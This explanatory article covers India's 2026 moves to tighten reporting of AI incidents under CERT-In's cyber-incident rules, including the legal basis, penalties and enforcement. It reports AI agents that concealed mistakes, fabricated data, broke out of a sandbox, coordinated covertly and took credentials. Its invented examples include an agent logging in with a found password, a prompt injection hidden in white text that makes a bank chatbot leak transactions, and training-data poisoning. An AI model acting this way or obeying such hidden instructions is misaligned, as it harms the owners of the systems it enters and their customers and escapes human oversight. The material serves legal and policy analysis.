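# India's plan to tighten the duty to report AI incidents (September 2026)

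## What the IT ministry said in September 2026

On 21 September 2026, sources in India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY, or the IT ministry) said that an obligation to report AI incidents to the authorities already exists, and that the ministry was tightening the rules for such reports. The Press Trust of India (PTI), a national news agency, carried the remarks the same day in a story that Business Standard published as *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026). The ministry makes and carries out national IT policy and oversees the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), which receives reports of cyber incidents.

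The sources were responding to a question about whether the ministry would tighten the mechanism for notifying incidents, after several recent cases in which AI agents had taken actions beyond their intended tasks. (An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools and accounts to carry out tasks by itself. It can log in to a service, run code or send a message without a person approving each step.) The sources replied that "cyber incidents include an incident of this nature" and that, at present, "an obligation to report exists". They said the ministry would have to "tighten the norms, timeframe and content of the reporting" and added, "we are already doing that."

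They gave no new deadline, no list of the details that a stricter report would have to contain, and no date for any change.

### How much weight the answer can bear

PTI attributes the answer to unnamed "IT Ministry sources", not to the minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, whose remarks from four days earlier it quotes separately. The answer had no legal force. CERT-In can issue a direction, which is legally binding, or a guideline or an advisory, whose force is weaker or unclear. A remark to the press is none of these, so it did not change companies' duties.

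The wording is also slightly inconsistent. "We will have to" tighten the rules is an admission that the current ones fall short, and it puts the work in the future, while "We are already doing that" puts it in the present. A week later, Business Standard's *Why India needs to keep its AI push going* (2026) included only the second claim, reporting that the tightening was under way. That may well be true, but the sources pointed to no draft that anyone could check.

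The scope of the claim also varies between reports. In the direct quotation, "an incident of this nature" refers back to the question, so it means an AI agent acting beyond its task. PTI's own summary is broader than the quotation, stating that the government is concerned about AI safety and that the obligation to report "such incidents" exists today. Business Standard later paraphrased the claim more narrowly than either, referring to AI-related cybersecurity incidents. This narrow version is close to true by definition, since a cybersecurity incident is still one when an AI system takes part in it. PTI's version would be a much stronger claim, that India already has a general duty to report AI safety failures.

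### Cyber incidents and AI incidents

In India, "cyber incident" is a legal category covering the security events that organisations must report to CERT-In. The agency takes its mandate from the Information Technology Act of 2000. According to the Press Information Bureau, the government's press office, CERT-In is central to the country's cybersecurity architecture, and its tasks include overseeing incident management. In 2022 it ordered organisations to report listed cyber incidents within six hours of noticing them. The sources evidently meant this obligation, although they named neither the order nor the agency in the quoted answer.

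Indian law has no settled definition of "AI incident". The term ordinarily means an event in which an AI system causes harm or nearly does, whether or not computer security is compromised.

Cyber incidents and AI incidents overlap only partly. An ordinary ransomware attack that locks a hospital's files is a cyber incident, but it need not involve AI. If a bank's credit model rejects applicants because of their caste, most people would call that an AI incident, even though nobody has broken into anything. If an AI agent finds a password nobody gave it and uses it to enter another company's server, that is both. The ministry's claim is most plausible for incidents like this last one, and becomes weaker as the harm moves away from computer security.

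Some Indian researchers had already concluded that the law leaves a gap. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy*, found that Indian rules cover cybersecurity and data breaches but not AI-specific incidents. Their finding is awkward for the ministry because both work for the state, Avinash Agarwal at the Department of Telecommunications and Manisha Nene at an institute under the Ministry of Defence. They studied telecommunications, so the same gap may not exist in every sector, but CERT-In's regime also applies outside telecoms. A month later, Raju and Ravindran (2025) of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras proposed a national scheme in a discussion paper, *AI Incident Reporting Framework for India*. Their proposal would have had much less point if India already had a general duty to report AI incidents.

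### The events behind the question

On 16 September, five days before the ministry's answer, OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, published six reports of unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its own models. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*, all six cases arose during training or evaluation, and they included attempts to conceal mistakes, fabricate data and act without permission. Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) adds that models had also acquired credentials without authorisation and communicated across test environments that were supposed to be isolated.

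The same article reports that AI agents broke out of their sandbox, the closed environment in which developers test software, and worked together through an external message board. They then obtained credentials linked to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets online. Business Standard reported that some in the industry saw this as crossing a red line.

These cases are a fair first test of what the sources' phrase "an incident of this nature" covers, and the results differ. Taking someone's credentials looks like a security event. Fabricating data in an evaluation is a worrying model failure, but it need not affect the security of any computer. OpenAI's new disclosure framework covers both because it sorts events by what the model did, including unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems. The framework is also the company's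 own. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, reported that OpenAI was introducing a process for raising safety issues internally, which is different from a duty to tell a government.

The question to the ministry also came during a wider debate about how fast AI should be developed. Researchers and safety experts at leading companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had recently issued stark public warnings about frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, with some warning of catastrophe for humanity. OpenAI wrote, alongside its six reports, that it did not think the industry had solved alignment (getting models to do what their developers intend) and monitoring well enough to continue responsibly "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". People calling for a slower pace used the slogan "pacing the frontier". The Trump administration opposed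 a halt, arguing that it could undermine American leadership and give China an advantage.

### Vaishnaw's remarks of 17 September

Vaishnaw's remarks about AI on Thursday 17 September, unlike those of the unnamed sources, were about regulation in general. He said every new technology brings benefits and risks, so regulation always has a role, which is "primarily about user safety". He thought the problem was harder for AI than for physical technologies such as nuclear power, where people can imagine fairly easily what being safe would involve. He said the government was working with industry to find the right way to regulate AI.

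The Telugu-language account *ఏఐ దూకుడుకు బ్రేకులు?* (Satya, 2026) says the remarks were made in an interview. It adds that India has no single AI law. Instead, the Information Technology Act, the data protection act and other rules each apply to some aspects of AI, and the government was discussing with technology companies whether it needed more rules.

The minister was still looking for the right form of regulation on the Thursday, and on the Monday sources in his ministry were saying that the relevant obligation already existed. These positions are compatible, because a state can have a working duty to report security breaches and still lack rules on deepfakes or unsafe chatbots. But the sources did not make that distinction, and the ministry has relied on existing law for some time. Its India AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 recommended using existing legal frameworks for emerging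 risks, and one of their lead authors told the German broadcaster DW that the Indian approach "favors self-regulation and voluntary measures".

By the summer of 2026 the ministry's senior figures were less sure that existing law was enough. Vaishnaw said in June that the current information technology law was written well before AI's rapid emergence. In July S. Krishnan, the IT secretary and the ministry's top civil servant, said the time had probably come to look at separate legislation, according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026). Krishnan thought the existing provisions had been adequate for the first concerns about deepfakes and synthetic content, and declined to give a date for a new law. In October the minister promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month, according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations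 next month* (2026), but Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported on 6 December that it was late.

### Why the ministry sees no reason to pause

Most of the 21 September story is about the pace of AI development rather than incident reporting. Asked whether India was considering a slowdown, the sources said, "We are not at the frontier end of it". The trouble was arising with frontier models, they said, which India had never necessarily set out to build. They said India wanted applications and models that work for its own people. They shared the concern about safety but saw no need to stop any Indian research.

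India does build AI models. The IndiaAI Mission, the government's AI programme, has selected 20 proposals for home-grown models to support, 12 for large language models and eight for small ones. The largest model that Business Standard mentions, from the company Sarvam, has 105 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). The mission also pays for computing. By July the government had approved 237 projects and allocated 9.3 million hours of time on graphics processors, the chips that run most AI work. The ministry's point is about India's position in the AI race, and outside observers mostly agree with it. Analysts interviewed for *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026), by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, thought that wider adoption of AI, and handling its consequences, was the more immediate concern for a country not yet pushing the frontier.

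This seems a sound argument against a pause. If the danger comes from the most capable models, and nobody in India is training one, then stopping Indian research would do little to reduce it. But if anything, the ministry's description of India strengthens the case for a good incident reporting system. A country that mainly uses other people's models still has to deal with their failures in its banks, hospitals and government portals, and it knows less about those models than their developers do.

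Two people from Indian industry drew different conclusions from roughly these facts when Business Standard spoke to them that week. Chetan Mangalwedhe, who runs TalentiFi-X, called India "overwhelmingly a deployer of others' models" and wanted regulation to stay voluntary for those who build models but be binding on those who deploy them in areas such as hiring, credit and insurance. He would change his mind if an Indian laboratory began training models at frontier scale, or if a deployed system caused systemic harm in India. Srinivas Padmanabhuni, chief technology officer of AiEnsured, wanted binding oversight of frontier AI now, under an independent regulator with power to demand tests, investigate incidents and delay releases. Both men have a commercial interest in the outcome, most plainly Padmanabhuni, whose firm tests AI.

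The six OpenAI cases that prompted the question to the ministry all arose in training or evaluation, before any customer had deployed anything. They give a reason to doubt Mangalwedhe's division, at least for reporting, because a duty that fell only on deployers would not have covered any of them.

On 29 September, President Trump and leading technology firms signed a voluntary safety pact, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Industry experts told PTI that India should write its own framework to suit its languages, scale and application-focused industry, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India Should Build Own AI Safety Framework, Not Copy US Pact* (2026). They disagreed about whether voluntary measures would be enough.

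### Three questions about the duty

Whether the duty exists as the sources described it depends on how broadly the law defines a cyber incident. The definition could include any case where an AI agent exceeds its task, or only cases where the agent also breaches someone's security.

It is also unclear what tightening would change. "Timeframe" presumably means the deadline, but the first deadline is already six hours, which leaves little room to shorten it. The ministry might instead add later deadlines for fuller reports. "Content" suggests more required detail, perhaps about the model involved and what it did. "Norms" is the vaguest of the three words. It could mean changes to which events are reportable or which companies must report them, or only new guidance.

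The wording "An obligation to report exists" leaves unclear who must report. When an AI agent enters an Indian company's system, those who might have to report include that company, the business that was running the agent, and the model provider, meaning the company that developed the model and offers it to others. The provider may well be abroad, and it may also be the only one that knows what happened. The public learned of OpenAI's six cases, for example, because OpenAI chose to publish them.

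## The law behind the duty, the companies it binds and the penalties

The duty to report cyber incidents to CERT-In comes from a section of the Information Technology Act of 2000, rules the government made under the Act, and an order CERT-In issued in 2022. The six-hour deadline appears only in the order. But the order takes its definitions from the Act and the rules, and its penalty from the Act, so working out whether an AI company has to report means reading all three.

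### From the Act to the six-hour rule

Section 70B of the Act does not itself require anyone to report anything. *Section 70B in The Information Technology Act, 2000* (Government of India, 2000) lists CERT-In's functions, which include collecting information on cyber incidents and coordinating the response to them. Sub-section (6) allows CERT-In to "call for information and give direction" to service providers, intermediaries (businesses that store or carry other people's data, such as web hosts and telecom operators), data centres, companies and "any other person". Sub-section (7) makes it an offence not to comply. Parliament therefore gave CERT-In the power to order people to report, but did not decide who would report, what they would report or how fast.

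The government filled in part of this with its *Information Technology (The Indian Computer Emergency Response Team ...) Rules* (2014), usually called the 2013 Rules because of the year in their full title. They define a cyber incident and contain the first reporting duty, in rule 12. Anyone affected by a cyber security incident may report it, and reporting is mandatory for certain listed types. Service providers, intermediaries, data centres and companies have to report "within a reasonable time" of the incident or of noticing it. CERT-In needs written consent or a court order to reveal who reported or suffered an incident, with exceptions for national security and for improving the country's cybersecurity.

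On 28 April 2022 CERT-In replaced the "reasonable time" allowed for reporting incidents with six hours, in its *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act* (2022). The order took effect 60 days later. It lists 20 types of incident, the last of which covers attacks on AI and machine-learning systems. It also requires organisations to keep their system logs for 180 days, synchronise their clocks and name a contact person, and it extends the reporting duty to government organisations, which rule 12 does not name. CERT-In said it issued the order because the information it needed to analyse incidents was sometimes missing or hard to get from the companies concerned.

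The 2022 Directions also leave CERT-In a good deal of freedom to change what goes into a report. The agency publishes the methods and formats for reporting on its website, and both the Rules and the Directions allow it to update them. It can also order a particular organisation to hand over information in a set format by a set time, including in "near real-time". The content of reports is therefore legally the easiest to change of the things the ministry's sources promised to tighten. CERT-In could ask for more detail by changing its form, but a binding change to the six-hour deadline would need a new direction or a higher legal instrument.

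### Did CERT-In have the power?

Some Indian lawyers think the 2022 Directions are invalid. *CERT-In Direction needs revisiting* (Nishith Desai Associates, 2022) argues that section 70B(6), read with rule 15, only allows CERT-In to direct a specific organisation, not to legislate for the whole economy. Rule 15 gives this argument some support because it requires CERT-In to send its directions by signed email, fax or registered post, which suits a letter to one company much better than an order to every company in India.

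The firm's other main point concerns the penalty. Before the Directions, a company that broke rule 12 by failing to report an incident faced a fine of at most 25,000 rupees under section 45, the Act's catch-all penalty. Afterwards, the same failure could lead to a year in prison. The firm argued that CERT-In had in effect amended the Rules and the Act, even though only the central government can amend the Rules (and must lay the changes before Parliament) and only Parliament can amend the Act.

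This second argument seems to depend on the first. Parliament set the prison term for disobeying a direction, so if the 2022 Directions are a valid direction, the penalty comes from the Act, not from CERT-In. On the first argument, the text of sub-section (6) supports CERT-In at least as much as the lawyers, because it names whole classes of recipients and does not require CERT-In to address them one by one. A court could reasonably decide either way.

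SnTHostings, a company that sells web hosting and virtual private networks (VPNs), challenged the legality of the Directions in the Delhi High Court, and the court issued notice to the government side, according to the Internet Freedom Foundation's *Delhi HC issues notice in SnTHosting's challenge to legality of CERT-In's Directions*. The company mainly objected to collecting its customers' personal data and sharing it with CERT-In, so a ruling in its favour might not affect the six-hour rule. The public material on the case does not show how it ended. CERT-In was still telling organisations to follow the six-hour rule in May 2026, and a company would be unwise to plan on the rule being void.

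### Who has to report

The 2022 Directions name five groups: service providers, intermediaries, data centres, bodies corporate and government organisations. "Body corporate" is the widest of these. CERT-In's *FAQs on Cyber Security Directions* (2022) take the definition from another section of the Act, under which it means any company, firm, sole proprietorship or "association of individuals engaged in commercial or professional activities". A company that makes a chatbot would therefore be bound whether or not it is also an intermediary, so that question matters much less here than it can under other Indian internet rules.

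The duty applies regardless of size, revenue or sector, so a start-up has the same duty as a large bank. Two founders who have begun selling a product but have not yet registered a company probably have it too. Private individuals do not have this duty. The Act allows CERT-In to direct "any other person", but the agency did not use those words in its reporting order, and its FAQs confirm that the order does not cover individual citizens.

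The Directions clearly bind government organisations, but these organisations are not on the list of possible offenders in section 70B(7). A prosecutor would have to argue that a ministry or a public hospital is a "person" or fits one of the other categories. If an AI agent enters a government portal, the organisation responsible for the portal must report it, but it is doubtful that the organisation could be penalised for failing to do so.

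The Directions fully cover an Indian company that only uses somebody else's model, because nothing in them depends on who built the software. The nearest case in the FAQs is an attack on an outsourcing firm's servers that exposes a client's data. CERT-In says that any entity that notices the incident has to report it, and that no one can transfer the duty or be indemnified against it. If a bank rents a model from an outside provider and learns that an intruder has used it to extract customer records, the bank has to report the incident, even if the contract leaves all incident notices to the provider. A confidentiality clause would not excuse the bank either, since CERT-In regards the statutory duty as overriding such clauses.

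The same reasoning applies to the model provider, which matters for AI agents. Rule 12 is mainly about organisations "affected by" an incident, which most naturally means victims. The 2022 Directions drop this limit, and their deadline begins when an organisation notices an incident or someone tells it of one. If a company reads its own logs and finds that its agent has broken into another firm's server, it has noticed a cyber incident and, on a literal reading, must report it even though it was not the victim. The company could reply that the older limit still applies because the list of reportable incidents refers back to rule 12. The literal reading seems better, particularly given CERT-In's answer about "any entity which notices", but that answer comes from a document that, according to its opening note, is not a legal document.

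### Companies outside India

Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide whose India chapter is by the Mumbai firm ANA Law Group, says the Act applies to conduct abroad if it involves a computer system or network located in India, regardless of the offender's nationality or location. The guide adds that CERT-In's directions may extend to foreign entities that offer services in India or whose incidents affect Indian infrastructure.

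CERT-In goes further in its public guidance. In its FAQs, it addresses whether the Directions bind foreign firms with Indian customers. It cites sections 1 and 75 of the Act, which contain the rule on conduct abroad, and says the Directions apply to "any entity whatsoever" in the matter of cyber incidents. Service providers with no physical presence in India must still name a contact person if they offer services to users there.

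Whether a foreign model provider with Indian users must report therefore depends on the incident. If its agent enters a server in Mumbai, a computer in India is involved and the case for a duty to report is strong. If an attacker steals Indian users' conversations from a data centre in Virginia, the case is weaker. CERT-In would presumably expect a report because the company serves people in India, but the provider could argue that every computer the intruder accessed was in the United States. If a model misbehaves in a closed test in California that involves no Indian system, the Act does not seem to apply, and CERT-In cannot extend it through an FAQ, however broadly worded.

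Even in the strong case, the failure to report takes place in an office abroad, so the prosecution would have to persuade a court that not reporting an intrusion into an Indian computer is conduct that "involves" that computer. This reading is sensible, because otherwise the rule on conduct abroad would have almost no effect on reporting duties, but the text does not settle the question.

A developer that publishes open models (models whose weights anyone can download and run) and has no Indian office is the hardest to bring within the duty. The Directions do not apply to hobbyists. A company counts as a body corporate, but putting a file on the internet is not obviously the same as offering a service to users in India. When somebody in Pune runs the model on their own machine and it causes a security incident, the person or company running it will notice, but the developer often won't know.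 The developer might come under the duty if someone wrote to tell it what had happened, since the time limit for reporting also runs from being told of an incident. That would be a weak basis for a prosecution, and India would have few practical means of enforcing the result. A company that also runs its open model for paying customers in India is, for those customers, in the same position as any other foreign model provider.

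### Directions, guidelines and advisories

CERT-In publishes many documents, and several in 2026 were about AI. Whether a company may lawfully ignore one depends on the power CERT-In used to issue it. CERT-In issues guidelines, advisories, vulnerability notes and white papers under section 70B(4)(e), and directions under sub-section (6). Sub-section (7) makes it an offence only to fail to comply with a direction or to fail to provide information that CERT-In has called for, so ignoring a guideline is not an offence under that sub-section.

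The government makes the same distinction in describing its own work. An answer in India's parliamentary records lists the 2022 Directions with their legal basis in sub-section (6), and separately lists the June 2023 security guidelines for government bodies and an advisory that CERT-In sent to ministries in November 2023.

Advisories are less clear-cut than guidelines because they can carry some legal force. Under rule 15 of the 2013 Rules, a designated CERT-In officer may issue "directions or advisory", and the recipients must comply with either. But the officer must send it by signed email, fax or registered post, so a PDF on CERT-In's website is not enough. The later rules on punishing non-compliance also mention only directions and requests for information. On this reading, a company that ignored a properly served advisory would have broken the Rules and could face the catch-all penalty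 in section 45, but not prison.

An advisory that CERT-In issues as a formal direction is a direction, so Chambers's description of advisories as "de facto binding standards when issued as formal directions" is true but not very helpful.

CERT-In published a blueprint on AI-assisted attacks on 25 May 2026. JSA's *Indian Computer Emergency Response Team issues blueprint for reducing exposure* (2026), a note by an Indian law firm, treats it as guidance rather than binding regulation. The blueprint recommends, for example, that organisations patch certain actively exploited flaws within 12 hours where feasible and build emergency shutdown controls for AI agents. A company that does neither has not committed an offence under section 70B(7). The blueprint also repeats the six-hour reporting rule, but that rule comes from the 2022 Directions, so a company that ignores it risks prosecution.

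The AI audit guidelines that CERT-In issued on 4 November 2026 would likewise bind companies under threat of prosecution only so far as CERT-In had invoked sub-section (6). The word "guidelines" in the title suggests that CERT-In used the weaker power, but the title isn't decisive.

Guidance can still have consequences. JSA calls the blueprint a detailed benchmark and a sign of what regulators will come to expect. A court deciding whether a company took reasonable care might well look at it. Contracts can make a guideline compulsory between the parties, and sector regulators can make it compulsory for the firms they supervise.

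### The penalties

In 2023, Parliament multiplied the fine for not reporting by 100. It did so in the Ministry of Law and Justice's *The Jan Vishwas (Amendment of Provisions) Act, 2023* (2023), which amended dozens of statutes, mostly to replace criminal punishments with civil ones. The Act's changes to the IT Act took effect on 30 November 2023, under MeitY's notification *S.O. 4745(E)* (2023). The figures below come from MeitY's comparison of the old and new text, *Gazette Notifications regarding date of appointment* (2023).

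| Provision | Before 30 November 2023 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Section 70B(7): disobeying a CERT-In direction or request for information | Up to one year in prison, a fine of up to 100,000 rupees (one lakh), or both | Up to one year in prison, a fine of up to 10 million rupees (one crore), or both |
| Section 45: breaking a rule that has no penalty of its own | Up to 25,000 rupees, as a penalty or as compensation | A penalty of up to 100,000 rupees, plus compensation of up to one million rupees from a company |

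The new maximum fine is about 100,000 US dollars, which is serious for a start-up but trivial for a large model provider. The prison term is therefore the more important threat for big companies. It can apply to the people in charge of a company's business, because section 85 of the Act makes them liable for the company's offences as well, unless they can show that they did not know about the offence or that they took due care.

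The Jan Vishwas Act amended eleven sections of the IT Act and removed the prison terms from most of those that had them. Intermediaries that deliberately fail to preserve data, for instance, used to risk three years in prison and now face only a penalty of up to 2.5 million rupees. Of the eleven, only section 70B and section 69B, which concerns the monitoring of internet traffic, still provide for prison. Parliament evidently regarded disobeying CERT-In as more serious than most other breaches of the Act.

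The amendment also widened the gap that had bothered lawyers at Nishith Desai Associates, between the fine for disobeying a direction and the catch-all penalty for breaking a rule. When they wrote, the fine was four times the penalty. Leaving compensation aside, it is now a hundred times the penalty, so more money depends on whether the six-hour rule is a valid direction.

Companies that look up the fine may find the old maximum of 100,000 rupees, which still appears in CERT-In's 2022 FAQs and in the copy of section 70B on Indian Kanoon, a widely used legal database. The Jan Vishwas Act also requires fines to rise every three years by ten per cent of the minimum fine. Counting from the day the IT Act changes took effect, the first increase fell due at the end of November 2026. But section 70B(7) sets only a maximum, so there is no minimum from which to calculate an increase, and the ceiling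 appears to remain at 10 million rupees. A further Jan Vishwas bill, introduced in March 2026, proposed changes to 80 Acts. The examples in PRS Legislative Research's summary for legislators, *The Jan Vishwas (Amendment of Provisions) Bill, 2026* (2026), do not include the IT Act.

CERT-In has promised in its FAQs to use the penal power "reasonably" and when non-compliance is deliberate. This may reassure a company that missed the deadline in the confusion of an attack, but the company could not rely on the promise in court, because the offence Parliament enacted does not depend on intent.

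### What is known about enforcement

Under section 70B(8), a court may take up the offence only if an officer authorised by CERT-In files a complaint, so the victim of an unreported breach cannot start a prosecution. The 2013 Rules require several more steps, which should prevent hasty prosecutions and probably prevent most others too. The officer responsible for the direction reports the non-compliance to CERT-In's Director General within two days of the deadline. The case then goes to a review committee of five officials, chaired by the IT secretary, with members from the law and home ministries and the telecoms department. The Director General authorises an officer to file a complaint only after the committee has decided to treat the lapse as an offence.

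No public record shows how many complaints CERT-In has taken to court under section 70B(7), or whether any concerned a missed report. Some may have, since many cases in India's lower courts attract no attention. But the government has had several occasions to mention prosecutions and has not done so. In December 2019 members of the Lok Sabha, the lower house of Parliament, asked what action CERT-In had taken against companies that failed to report. MeitY's *Nodal Cyber Security Agency* (2019), the minister's answer, says that the companies receive "appropriate notices". It does not give the number of notices or mention any penalties. The six-hour rule did not yet exist, so a company could still argue about what a reasonable time was.

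The best evidence on the six-hour rule is from its first year. The technology news site MediaNama used India's Right to Information Act to ask CERT-In how many organisations were complying. The agency did not know and had generally not asked, according to MediaNama's *No details on how many entities have complied with CERT-In's cybersecurity directions* (2023). It did disclose that 1,227 organisations had registered or updated a contact person between late June 2022 and the end of January 2023. India had more than 1.4 million active registered companies, so even if all 1,227 organisations were companies, fewer than one in a thousand had met what is probably the easiest requirement in the Directions.

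CERT-In also told MediaNama that only 15 organisations had reported an incident within six hours. This number is hard to interpret, because a company with no incident has nothing to report and the article does not give the number that reported late. Still, 15 is tiny for a country of India's size, and hard to explain unless most organisations were missing the deadline or not reporting at all.

The exercise is now hard to repeat because in November 2023 the government added CERT-In to the list of security agencies exempt from the Right to Information Act, one week before the hundredfold increase in the fine took effect. The exemption came up in a case before the Central Information Commission, which hears appeals over refused requests. The applicant, Anushka Jain, had asked about notices demanding compliance with a different part of the Directions, which covers supplying information and naming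 a contact person, and about any proceedings that followed. CERT-In replied that it had sent such notices only to VPN providers, and gave no figure for proceedings. Samariya (2024), in *Anushka Jain vs Deptt Of Information Technology*, found the reply sufficient and closed the appeal.

CERT-In recorded 1,402,809 incidents in 2021, 1,391,457 in 2022 and 1,592,917 in 2023, according to a ministry answer held by the Parliament of India. For 2025 the Press Information Bureau gives more than 2.94 million, over three times the total the ministry had reported for 2004 to October 2019. These totals do not measure whether companies obey the law, because they combine incidents "reported to and tracked by" CERT-In. They therefore include what the agency detects with its own monitoring systems, and it does not publish the two separately. The total fell slightly in 2022, even though the six-hour rule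 took effect halfway through that year. One might have expected a jump if the rule had produced a wave of new reports.

The Press Information Bureau's review of CERT-In's work in 2025 gives figures for alerts, drills, training sessions and the 231 firms approved to carry out security audits, but not for late reports, notices or fines. The audits could in principle check whether companies report their incidents, but neither the review nor the parliamentary answers include results from such checks.

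CERT-In may also lack the staff and money to do much more. In March 2026 a parliamentary committee examined its shortage of both and concluded that its work "requires expenditure commensurate to achieve these objectives", ThePrint reported. Reading more detailed reports and pursuing companies that never report incidents would add to that work.

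## Which AI events have to be reported

An AI event has to be reported to CERT-In if it meets the legal definition of a cyber incident and fits one of the 20 types in the annex to CERT-In's 2022 Directions. Neither condition depends on whether an AI system took part, so the annex's ordinary entries on break-ins and leaks cover more of what AI agents do than its entry on AI.

### The legal definition

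Agarwal and Nene quote both definitions in the 2013 Rules. Under rule 2(g), a "cyber incident" is a real or suspected adverse event that causes an offence, or harms critical services by impairing the confidentiality, integrity or availability of electronic systems, resulting in, for example, unauthorised access or disruption. The definition also covers events that threaten public safety, undermine public confidence, hurt the national economy or weaken the country's security.

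Rule 2(h) defines a "cyber security incident" more narrowly, as a real or suspected event that violates an "explicitly or implicitly applicable security policy". The event must also result in unauthorised access, denial of service or disruption, unauthorised use of a computer, or unauthorised changes to data.

The grammar of rule 2(g) leaves its scope unclear. A chatbot giving dangerous medical advice might count as a cyber incident, even though no computer was compromised, if "threatens public safety" stands alone, but not if the phrase depends on the earlier words about impairing systems. Companies rarely need to settle this, because the six-hour rule applies only to incidents "as mentioned in Annexure I", and the annex's heading uses the narrower term "cyber security incidents".

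Neither definition requires an attacker. An employee's mistake can violate a security policy, and so can a piece of software.

### The annex and its AI entry

CERT-In expanded its list of reportable incident types from 11 to 20 in 2022, according to *India new onerous cyber security framework and breach reporting obligations*, a note by the law firm Linklaters. The last entry in CERT-In's annex, number xx, covers "attacks or malicious/suspicious activities" affecting systems, servers, software or applications "related to Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning". In its FAQs, CERT-In describes these as attacks that target machine-learning models "with the intention to cause a malfunction", for instance by feeding a model deceptive data so that it behaves wrongly.

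In that explanation, the AI system is the victim. The September question to the ministry was about the reverse case, in which AI agents act on other people's systems. If an agent logs in to a supplier's accounts server with a password it has found, the affected system is that server, which may have nothing to do with AI. A lawyer could argue that the agent is itself an AI application, and that its suspicious behaviour therefore "affects" an AI application. But the FAQs weigh against this reading, and a court dealing with an offence that carries a prison term would probably prefer the natural meaning.

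Several general entries fit much better. The explanations below paraphrase those in CERT-In's FAQs, and the examples are invented.

| Entry in the annex | CERT-In's explanation | What an AI agent might do |
|---|---|---|
| i. Targeted scanning or probing of critical networks or systems | Gathering information about critical computers and networks | Map a power company's network while looking for a way to finish its task |
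| ii. Compromise of critical systems or information | Gaining control of a computer without permission | Use a software flaw to take over a hospital's server |
| iii. Unauthorised access of IT systems or data | Access without authorisation, for example through weak passwords or poor controls | Log in with a password nobody gave it |
| xi. Data breach | Taking information without the system owner's knowledge or authorisation | Copy another company's customer records |
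| xii. Data leak | Release of confidential data to an untrusted environment, possibly by accident | Post internal files on a public website |

Entry iii is the most useful of these for AI agents. It is also more legally secure than the AI entry, because it was already in the list attached to the 2013 Rules and would survive if a court struck down the 2022 Directions.

### Whether an attack needs a human who intends it

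Neither the Directions nor the FAQs define "attack". The FAQs mostly assume that a person is behind an attack, and mention adversaries, cybercriminals and malicious actors. The word ordinarily implies this too. On this reading, an AI agent that breaks into a server because that was the quickest way to finish its task has not attacked anyone, unless the people running it wanted it to break in.

Some evidence supports a wider meaning. CERT-In describes distributed denial-of-service attacks as floods of traffic from "compromised/misconfigured" computers, and a misconfigured computer has no intentions. The AI entry also covers "suspicious" activities, which suggests that a company can have something to report before it has established a motive. Hindustan Times' *The two kinds of AI attacker CERT-In flagged* (2026) reports that on 15 October 2026 CERT-In warned about agents that had strayed out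 of AI companies' safety tests as well as agents run by criminals. The agency reportedly said that both had exploited old and well-known security gaps. But the warning was advice on defending networks, not an interpretation of the annex, and "attacker" in the headline may be the newspaper's own word.

Whether an attack must be intentional hardly matters for an agent that enters someone else's system, since entry iii does not contain the word "attack". It does matter when the only entries that might fit are about attacks. Suppose a shopping agent crashes a small retailer's website by checking its prices thousands of times a minute. The outage meets the definition of a cyber security incident. But the annex lists denial-of-service "attacks", which CERT-In explains as an attempt to make a computer unavailable, and nobody was trying to do that. Whether the retailer has to report the crash is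 unclear.

### Whether the incident has to be serious

The Directions set no severity threshold. Alston Privacy, an American law firm's blog, also reads the duty as applying regardless of how severe the incident is or whether it affected any data or systems.

The FAQs complicate this. In an answer about incomplete information, CERT-In says that companies should report an incident within six hours if it appears in the annex and also meets one of four criteria:

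- it is a severe incident, such as an intrusion or a ransomware infection, on any part of the public information infrastructure
- it is a data breach or data leak
- it is among the "large-scale or most frequent incidents", such as intrusions into computers or websites
- it affects people's safety.

A company could infer that other incidents in the annex can wait longer. If an agent entered one private firm's server and copied nothing, this might meet none of the four criteria, depending on what "most frequent" means. But reporting it would be safer, because a prosecutor could rely on the Directions, which make no such exception and are binding, while the FAQs are not. The criterion for data breaches and leaks has no minimum size, so the loss of a single customer's confidential record counts on either reading.

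### Six examples

These six events are invented. In each of them, the 2022 Directions bind the company and the computers are in India.

**An agent enters a third party's system.** A logistics company tells its agent to find out why a delivery is late. The agent comes across a supplier's administrator password in an old email and logs in to the supplier's server. This is unauthorised access under entry iii, so the duty to report applies whether or not anyone at the logistics company wanted it to happen. If the agent also copies customer records, this is also a data breach.

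It is less clear whether the event must be reported if the supplier had given the logistics company an account for placing orders, and the agent used it to cancel forty of them. The agent has exceeded its task, but it has not clearly broken into anything. The cancellations might meet the definition as unauthorised changes to data, but no entry in the annex obviously fits. This weakens the ministry's claim, because an agent can do a lot of damage with permissions it was given.

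**A hidden instruction makes a chatbot leak data.** A customer uploads a document to a bank's chatbot. White text on a white background in the document tells the model to list other customers' recent transactions, and the chatbot does so. This is called prompt injection. The duty to report clearly applies, because someone has manipulated an AI application (entry xx) and confidential data has left the bank (the entries on breaches and leaks). If the chatbot had revealed the transactions without any hidden instruction, the bank would still have to report a leak, since CERT-In's explanation of leaks includes accidents. But if a tester finds the flaw before any data escapes, the bank has only a vulnerability, and CERT-In says that reporting a vulnerability unconnected with an incident is not mandatory.

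**Someone poisons training data.** If an intruder gets into a hospital's storage and alters the X-ray images used to train a diagnostic model, so that the model misses fractures, the duty to report applies. The intruder has changed data without authorisation, and CERT-In's explanation of the AI entry describes almost exactly such a case.

The duty to report is less clear when someone plants false pages on the public web and a developer's own software collects them for training. The AI entry still seems to fit, because the attack is meant to corrupt a model. But nobody entered the developer's systems or altered its files, so it is harder to find the unauthorised access or change that the definition requires. The developer might have to argue about whether a corrupted model counts as a "disruption". A cautious company would report the attack. Bad data does not have to be reported if the only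 cause is annotators mislabelling it by mistake.

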